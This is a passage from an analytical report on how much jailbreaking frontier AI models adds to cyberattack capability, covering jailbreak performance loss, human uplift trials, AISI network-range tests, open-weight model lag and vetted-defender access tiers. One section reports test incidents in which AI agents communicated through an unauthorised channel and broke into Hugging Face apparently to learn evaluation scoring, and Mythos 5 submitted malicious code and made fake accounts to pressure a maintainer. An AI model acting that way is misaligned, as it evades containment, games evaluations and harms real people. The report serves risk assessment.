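| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 17.9 points (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% | 23.8 points (25%) |
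| Average | 61.2% → 40.8% | 20.4 points (33.1%) | 83.6% → 76.5% | 7.1 points (7.7%) |

Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions. On the other four tests, it dropped about three points on average. The cloning row also shows why points lost need to be distinguished from the share of accuracy lost. Opus lost more points there than Haiku did, but a smaller share of its accuracy, because it started much higher.

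How the jailbroken model compares with the alternatives matters more to an attacker than the drop in performance. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged 76.5% on the five tests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 77.6% without a jailbreak. So the average jailbreak reduced the strongest model's performance to about that of the previous release. If attackers could already use a model as good as Opus 4.5 without restrictions, that jailbreak would have gained them nothing on these questions.

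But attackers can choose a better jailbreak than the average one. Most of the 28 fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so their effect on accuracy doesn't matter in practice. One of them got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under this jailbreak and still scored roughly 82%, well above its predecessor. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this jailbreak that were better at evading the classifier didn't make the answers any worse.

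The researchers concluded that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on a jailbreak making it less capable. The finding is slightly more credible because it was inconvenient for the researchers' employer.

### From exam questions to intrusions

None of the five tests involved hacking. Many of the jailbreaks had been built to get around safeguards against biological weapons, so the researchers chose tests of biology and related science. They also used harmless questions, assuming that a jailbreak degrades harmful answers as much as harmless ones. All the models came from one company.

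Jailbreaks seem to interfere with reasoning more than with memory. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where working through a problem helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. This is weak evidence, because there were only five tests and they also differ in length and subject. But breaking into a network takes a lot of reasoning, so if the pattern is real, jailbroken models should do worse at it than the 7.7% suggests.

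A preliminary experiment in the same paper suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on agentic tasks than on exam questions. Zhu and colleagues gave an agent 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to search the web, use tools and delegate work to other agents. They used a variant of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, so that any drop in score would come from the jailbreak rather than from refusals. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks cut this by 40% on average, to about 35%. On the exam questions, the same model had lost 8% to 15%.

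Small losses can compound over a long task. If a jailbroken model is 95% as likely as usual to get each step right, and a task needs ten correct steps in a row, the model will finish the task about 60% as often as it normally would (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than this. A hacking agent has many chances to notice mistakes because it can see whether an exploit worked, while an agent writing a biology report may never learn that it was wrong. In cyberattacks, some of the loss may therefore appear as extra attempts and extra cost.

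The 40% figure is also unreliable. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. Most of these jailbreaks were designed for single questions, and someone who redesigned them for agents could probably preserve more of the model's ability. But the agents often dropped the jailbreak partway through and continued openly, where a monitor would have caught them. An attacker who had to stay hidden for the whole task might lose more of the model's ability. The experiment gives reason to expect a greater loss on long tasks, but not a usable estimate for a jailbroken model attacking a company.

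### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people attack computer systems. The resulting paper, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants included novices and people with some technical background, but no expert attackers. Only half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system.

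AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. The speed differences and most of the completion differences were not statistically significant.

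The trial was small enough that a real effect could fail to reach significance. If the 157 people had been split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 members. When around half the people finish, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, which is larger than the 18-point gain. The gap between 18 and 5 has an even wider margin, about 31 points, because both of those differences are uncertain. The trial is therefore compatible with AI helping novices a great deal and with AI not helping them at all.

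Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have dropped out, their times would make the AI group slower on average and hide part of the benefit.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. That could matter outside the laboratory, where beginners who get stuck in the first hour usually give up.

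Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those (about a fifth of all the AI users) needed three or more follow-ups. A jailbreak would have made those follow-ups unnecessary. We can't tell from the trial how many more people would have finished with a jailbreak, because nobody in it had a model without safeguards.

RAND's trial doesn't settle how much a jailbreak adds, for several reasons. The models had their safeguards in place, and by the time RAND published the results in May 2026, they were well behind the models under debate. The participants were less skilled than the attackers who can do the most damage. The comparison group had no AI at all, which is too low a baseline for judging a jailbreak.

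### The same challenges with newer models

RAND soon found that the choice of model mattered a lot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models work on a computer as agents. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy at the time. The agents solved all the challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their instructions and mainly stepped in when a process hung.

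The participants had spent up to eight hours on these challenges with chatbots from 2025, and nearly all had failed the harder ones. Some of the improvement must come from better models and some from the switch to agents. Someone using a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the right commands and work out what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. The two changes happened at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

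Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is plausible, but they ran the tests themselves and did not repeat them with novices. In at least one case, an agent also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so starting from scratch may take somewhat longer. No one was defending any of the practice systems.

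They describe their prompts as straightforward, so the agents apparently needed no jailbreak. By the spring of 2026, a paying customer could carry out attacks at this level with an ordinary product, so jailbreaking a stronger model for them would add very little.

### Experienced testers with a model that rarely refuses

A trial from November 2026 comes closer to testing a capable attacker with an unguarded model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and grouped them into 20 pairs with similar backgrounds. They randomly selected one member of each pair to have access to AI. Each participant had eight hours to break into an identical copy of a mock company network, which had one internet-facing zone and three internal zones behind a firewall.

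The AI was again Claude Code, but it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The researchers chose this model partly because it would help with authorised testing without constantly stopping over safety concerns, and partly because it did well on a test of cyber skills.

Experts scored each security problem that a participant found and proved, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. People with AI averaged 65.95 points, against 26.75 for people without it. The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. Thirteen of the 20 AI users found problems inside the internal network, where a real break-in becomes serious, compared with 3 of the 20 others.

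Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, more than the average AI user, but it never got into the internal network. It kept finding problems on one public website, but none of them gave it a way in. One participant's agent got stuck on the same website until the participant told it to try a different one, which led into the network. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking, and it got in. A third participant's agent reported the same thing, and that participant stopped.

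Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 used the same route. Two people without AI got in by a route that none of the AI users managed, and the highest score in the trial, 158, went to someone working without AI.

AI also made people more likely to test systems they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 AI users did so, compared with 2 of the others. This is a serious failing in a penetration tester, but a criminal wouldn't care about permission. However, an agent that probes every system it can reach is presumably easier to notice.

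This is the strongest evidence so far that AI helps skilled people break into networks. But it counts as much against the importance of jailbreaks as for it, because these participants more than doubled their average score with a model that hardly ever refused, for less than $10 each. An attacker can do the same, so their results belong in the baseline for judging what jailbreaks add. The people working without AI are not a realistic stand-in for today's attackers. In a survey by the same researchers, answered mostly from mainland China, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for it in the past year.

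The trial was also limited to one network and one model. Only three people in each group had extensive professional experience, so the results apply more to competent testers than to elite ones.

### Who gains more, novices or experts

The RAND trial gave weak evidence that novices gain more from AI, and a study of reverse engineering gave clearer evidence. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, and both attackers and defenders rely on it. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two puzzles each, one with an AI assistant and one without, and measured how much each person understood per minute. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and the assistant sometimes misled them, particularly about vulnerabilities.

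A hacking contest gave the opposite result. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The company reports that the AI teams had an advantage of 1.4 times overall and 4.1 times among elite teams. Less skilled teams had weaker results with AI, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest was much larger than any of the trials, but teams chose whether to use agents, and the elite teams that did may already have been better organised or better funded. The company also runs such contests as a business, and its report is aimed at people who hire security staff.

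The kind of AI used probably explains part of the disagreement. Basque and colleagues ran their study in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mostly explained or relabelled code. That helps a beginner a lot but adds little for someone who can already read the code. An agent does the work itself, leaving the person to choose targets, notice when it is stuck and check its claims, all of which experts do better.

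How much the expert adds also depends on how hard the task is for the agent. RAND's challenges were easy enough for the 2026 agents to solve with almost no help, so a novice should do about as well on them as an expert. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in another contest, agents working alone came second overall, ahead of most of the human teams. Yu and colleagues' network was harder, and the agent needed someone to redirect it. A tester in an unfamiliar network also has to decide what is worth trying, without the clear goal and definite answer of a contest puzzle.

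If this is right, better models will first help novices with the easier attacks and let experts reach harder ones. The boundary keeps moving as models improve. Even the Mythos-class models of spring 2026 did not remove the need for experts. Security companies testing them got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). At one of the companies, Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the flaws reported at first were false alarms, which a novice would have had trouble recognizing.

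Biology trials offer a comparison. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews such trials and lists 57 novices and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for that study. It also includes a 2024 biology trial that found no significant uplift. The two trials used different tasks, so they don't directly measure change over time, but a null result from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next.

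### How ability and skill combine

The two lines of research fit together in a simple formula. Let *A* be the frontier model's normal ability, *r* the share of it that survives the jailbreak, and *B* the ability of the best model the attacker could use anyway. Let *P*(*s*, *x*) be the chance that a person of skill *s* succeeds at a certain attack with a model of ability *x*. The uplift from the jailbreak is then

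uplift = *P*(*s*, *rA*) − *P*(*s*, *B*)

If *rA* is no higher than *B*, the jailbreak is pointless for everyone, however skilled. This happened on the science questions, where the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6 to the level of Opus 4.5. With the best jailbreak, *r* was about 0.98, which preserved nearly all of the model's lead. *r* also depends on the task. If jailbreaking really reduces performance on long attacks by 40%, a frontier model would need a big lead to be worth jailbreaking for them.

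When *rA* is higher than *B*, which attacks benefit from the jailbreak depends on the person's skill. If the free model can already carry out an attack with no guidance, anyone's chance of success is close to 1 with either model, so the jailbreak adds almost nothing. If an attack is too hard even for an expert with the jailbroken model, both chances are close to 0. The uplift comes from attacks in between, where the person would succeed with the jailbroken model but fail with the free one. For novices, these are attacks that the jailbroken model can carry out nearly alone, while for experts they are harder attacks that a person still has to steer.

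A jailbreak that causes the model to make more mistakes probably also hinders novices more than experts, because an expert can catch some of the mistakes, while a novice may spend hours following bad advice. Novices may also find it harder to get the jailbreak working, which the severity scale scores separately under ease of weaponisation.

None of these trials gave anyone a jailbroken frontier model, so the formula's most important term, *P*(*s*, *rA*), hasn't been measured directly in people. A trial that measured it would need at least three groups, each with both novices and experts: one using a frontier model without safeguards, one using the best open-weight model, and one using ordinary tools. The trial wouldn't need a jailbreak, because developers can make versions of their models that don't refuse, as Anthropic did for the agent experiment. Results from those versions would be an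 upper limit on *P*(*s*, *rA*), because they wouldn't include the jailbreak tax.

Such trials are hard to run because they need so many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in completion rates between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. Three groups at two skill levels would take more than 1,000 participants, over six times as many as RAND had, and half of them would have to be experts. By the time such a trial was finished, its models would be out of date. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run trials of this kind, and the solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks that researchers can reuse. Because RAND already had its challenges when it ran its follow-up, it could find out within months that its earlier result no longer described the models on sale.

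## Tests of models, and the gap to those anyone can download

For most attackers, the best model available without a jailbreak is an open-weight one. The gap between that model and a guarded one therefore limits how much a jailbreak can help them. Testers can measure the gap by having each model attempt the same attack on its own, which is far quicker than recruiting hundreds of people for a study.

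### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are isolated challenges, in which a model has to find or exploit a weakness in one small system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of them, covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and attacking websites. It uses 70 of these to compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while 8 normally take a specialist with at least ten years of it. Each model gets five attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

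AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It uses these times and a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the best models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are all too long by the same proportion, the 16-minute figure is too high, but the doubling time is unaffected.

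AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Unlike isolated challenges, they require the model to choose which machine to attack next, keep track of what it learned hours ago and back out of dead ends. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

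The ranges also leave out obstacles that attackers can face on real networks. The Last Ones has no security team or defensive software, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, and was designed to have a route to the end. A model that finishes it could probably take over a small, badly defended company network once someone had given it access, but finishing the range is poor evidence that the model could do the same to a well-run bank.

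The lack of defenders in these tests also affects comparisons between models, because it makes an unreliable model look more useful than it is. A model that completes an attack once in ten tries has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. The extra tries cost only money in a simulation, but in a monitored network any failed attempt may alert the security team, and the attacker may not get another.

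Testers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability. Their scores are therefore an upper limit on what a jailbreak could unlock, and the jailbreak itself may reduce the model's ability.

### The jump of April 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the earliest of Anthropic's Mythos models, became the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

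The two models solved nearly all of the isolated challenges. AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. A test can't show how far apart models are when they get nearly everything right, so comparisons of the strongest models now rely heavily on the ranges, where AISI often has only ten attempts per model.

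### GPT-6.2 Astra and the hardest range

AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether a model could find a way through a company network whose security design had already been reviewed.

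AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, so the result may somewhat overstate its ability. The test still had no security team watching, and AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

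Going from no successes to only successes on a range may overstate how much a model has improved. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed most of the challenges. A range magnifies improvements because an attack works only if every step does. If an attack has ten hard steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of its attempts, and one that gets each right 98% of the time finishes about 82%. But network owners care about finished attacks, so the range result is arguably more relevant to them.

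Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. AISI's 1 December report on the Zero Energy range covers neither, though AISI has since reported that the older Mythos 5 did not solve the range.

### How many months open-weight models trail

AISI measures the gap in time. For each leading open-weight model, it looks for closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) that did about as well, and counts the months between the releases. As of July 2026, the best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the isolated challenges, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

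This estimate describes the best open-weight model, and others can be much further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the isolated challenges, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI puts less weight on ranges like this one because it has so few. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance. A determined attacker would, so the real gap may be a little smaller.

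When an open model can do the same work as a closed one, an attacker has good reason to prefer the open model because it costs less. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the same kind of comparison, tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

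The research group Epoch AI separately estimates a lag of six to seven months, using an index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other things. Such estimates can shift by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 general benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so public tests alone probably understate the gap.

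A lag in months also doesn't show how much less the open-weight model can do. When the frontier moves slowly, a model five months behind is nearly as good, but just after a jump it may be far worse. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months after such a jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), jointly tested it, partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, those models turned 20 of the 41 flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

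On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the range in one of ten attempts. By the end of July, an attacker with a badly defended target who was willing to keep trying could therefore, though not reliably, do with a free model what no model had done before April.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released on 23 October, did repeat it. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal more training. Moonshot said the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily with the extra training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It attributed the rise partly to security material in the general training data and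 partly to security tasks among the practice problems. Moonshot then removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and measured the difference.

Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, with protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working exploit. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives 33.3% for Kimi K3 on the same test. The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only a sixth of the improvement since K3. (These scores are not comparable with the ones on ExploitBench, which uses different software and different rules.)

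Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The released model fits that aim if, as the company says, closed models that have been public for at least three months still do better. But curbing Kimi's hacking ability did very little to limit what attackers can do, because they could use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead. That model helped the penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' trial, and by Moonshot's own count it scores 85.7%.

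Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). AISI then compared it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges. One, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports the results, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the number of successful attempts.

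| Range | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | Mythos 5: came close, no success | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one success |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; Mythos 5: no success | Kimi K3.1 Pro: no success |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so either Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 could be the better hacker. But Mythos 5 showed no lead over Kimi close to the one GPT-6.2 Astra has over both. Kimi refused nothing, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42.

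These results bear on the dispute over Fable 5 because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, so even a perfect jailbreak of Fable 5 could do no better than Mythos 5 did in those tests. Anthropic's retest with weaker models suggests that the Amazon researchers had not unlocked everything in June, but even if they had, they would have gained roughly the capabilities of a model anyone could download in November.

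A full jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra, however, would give attackers a lot that they can't get from open-weight models. Astra solves Zero Energy every time, while the best open-weight model never does. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the present closed frontier in 2027. Counting AISI's lag of four to seven months from November 2026 puts that between March and June 2027.

### Two tests that reached real targets

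In July 2026, models under test twice attacked real targets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cyber abilities. METR, an independent testing group, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

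AISI had its own incident while testing several models on a security challenge with internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

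Neither incident was a jailbreak. Testers turn off the cyber safeguards to measure hacking ability, so there were none to get past, and no user was trying to trick the models into attacking these targets. The failure was in the models' own conduct and the testers' containment. Better jailbreak protection on the public products would not have prevented either incident.

These cases are still useful evidence about ability, because the targets were real. The agents got into Hugging Face, a working company with something to protect, which weakens the objection that success on a range without defenders means nothing outside it. The AISI case supports the objection a little, since one careful person was enough to stop the malicious code. The Hugging Face attack also doesn't show what a person with a jailbreak could do, because it involved hundreds of agents. A customer who tried to run that many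 jailbroken agents would need a great deal of money, and OpenAI would have many chances to notice.

### What a jailbreak brings forward

If open-weight models keep catching up, a jailbreak gives attackers a capability early that they would have got anyway. How early depends on three dates, all counted in months from the guarded model's release. Let *j* be when attackers find the jailbreak, *p* when the developer closes it, and *g* when an equally capable open-weight model appears. The jailbreak then provides uplift for

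months of uplift = min(*p*, *g*) − *j*

or for no time at all if this is negative. For Mythos-level ability on AISI's ranges, *g* was about five months, from the release of Fable 5 in June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. A full jailbreak found one month after release and never closed would have been worth four months. If Anthropic had closed it three weeks after attackers found it, it would have been worth three weeks.

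Jailbreaks shorten this lead further by making the model less capable. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6 to about the level of Opus 4.5, a model roughly three months older. If jailbreaks reduce hacking ability as much, a lead of four to seven months would shrink to between one and four. This estimate is rough because the experiment used science questions, and the best jailbreak barely reduced performance.

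All this depends on developers continuing to publish strong open-weight models. The open-weight models in these tests all came from Chinese companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reported. If such rules, or the developers' own caution, kept hacking ability out of the next generation of open-weight models, *g* would grow and jailbreaks would become more valuable. Moonshot's present policy of not extending the frontier has a milder effect, because the company can still follow a few months behind it.

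### Whether a few months matter

A lead of a few months can still matter a lot. An attacker who steals a company's data in May keeps it when everyone else gets the same tools in October. A group that can jailbreak each new release can also stay indefinitely four to seven months ahead of the models anyone can download. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that lead lets the group's model handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lead can be much bigger just after a jump in capability, as the Zero Energy results show. A full jailbreak also ends defenders' head start, which AISI calls preparation time.

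But most attackers don't need frontier models. Criminals who want money can choose badly defended victims, and open-weight models are already good enough to attack networks like The Last Ones. They can also attack widely used software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits after the fixes were public but before they reached users. Jailbroken models are also awkward to use for long attacks, because the developer's monitoring could catch them at any point in a run. On The Last Ones, AISI allows runs of up to 100 million tokens. To stay ahead indefinitely, attackers would need a new jailbreak for every release that works on every step of an intrusion and keeps working until the end.

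This reply is convincing for ordinary crime, but much weaker for a skilled, state-backed group that wants to get into one particular well-defended network. Such a group can't switch to an easier victim, may be able to find its own jailbreaks, and has the most use for the abilities that open-weight models still lack. It also already employs experts and builds its own tools, which reduces the uplift somewhat. AISI uses its ranges to compare models with one another, not with a team like that, so the results can't show how much uplift would remain.

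## Defenders' access, computing power and tools

An attacker who fully jailbreaks a public model can end up with the same model that vetted defenders use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any advantage defenders keep after a full jailbreak must come from something other than the model itself, such as earlier access, a bigger budget for running the model, or the right to repair the systems it examines.

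### Who gets the less guarded models

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic expected partners to search their code for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

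In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the Cyber Verification Program, a broader scheme that any security team can apply to join. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include the Mythos models.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had in May. In its examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live system. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, accepted a request to attack a live target, then built the attack and tested it on a local copy of the vulnerable software. Vetted defenders still could not use their version to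 steal credentials, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the classifiers that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, including exploit development. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version responds to advanced requests to do things like combine several exploits or bypass a login.

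| Version | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Defenders approved for general defensive work | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (the earlier model) | Defenders approved for advanced work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Defenders approved for advanced work | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on this test because the model itself still refuses after OpenAI removes the classifiers. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, so a typical vetted defender gets help with finding flaws and checking patches but very little with the most offensive work. OpenAI wrote the test to cover the sort of request that its ordinary models refuse, and it measures whether a model complies, not how well it does the work.

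The special training has increased the models' willingness more than their ability. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on one benchmark, but did worse at finding flaws in code and writing them up. On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome vulnerabilities that AISI used to test Kimi K3, Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limits, so it evidently agrees to some exploit work and the 2.0% understates what Blue users can do. A person who jailbroke Sol completely would therefore have had almost the same capabilities as members of the Red tier.

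The gap may be wider for GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI calls the model a major leap in security research. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Even organisations already in the Red tier must meet a further requirement, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

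OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The organisations included security companies, law enforcement agencies and defence organisations. Some defence organisations also carry out attacks, so "defender" here means someone OpenAI has approved for authorised work.

### Advantages that don't come from the model

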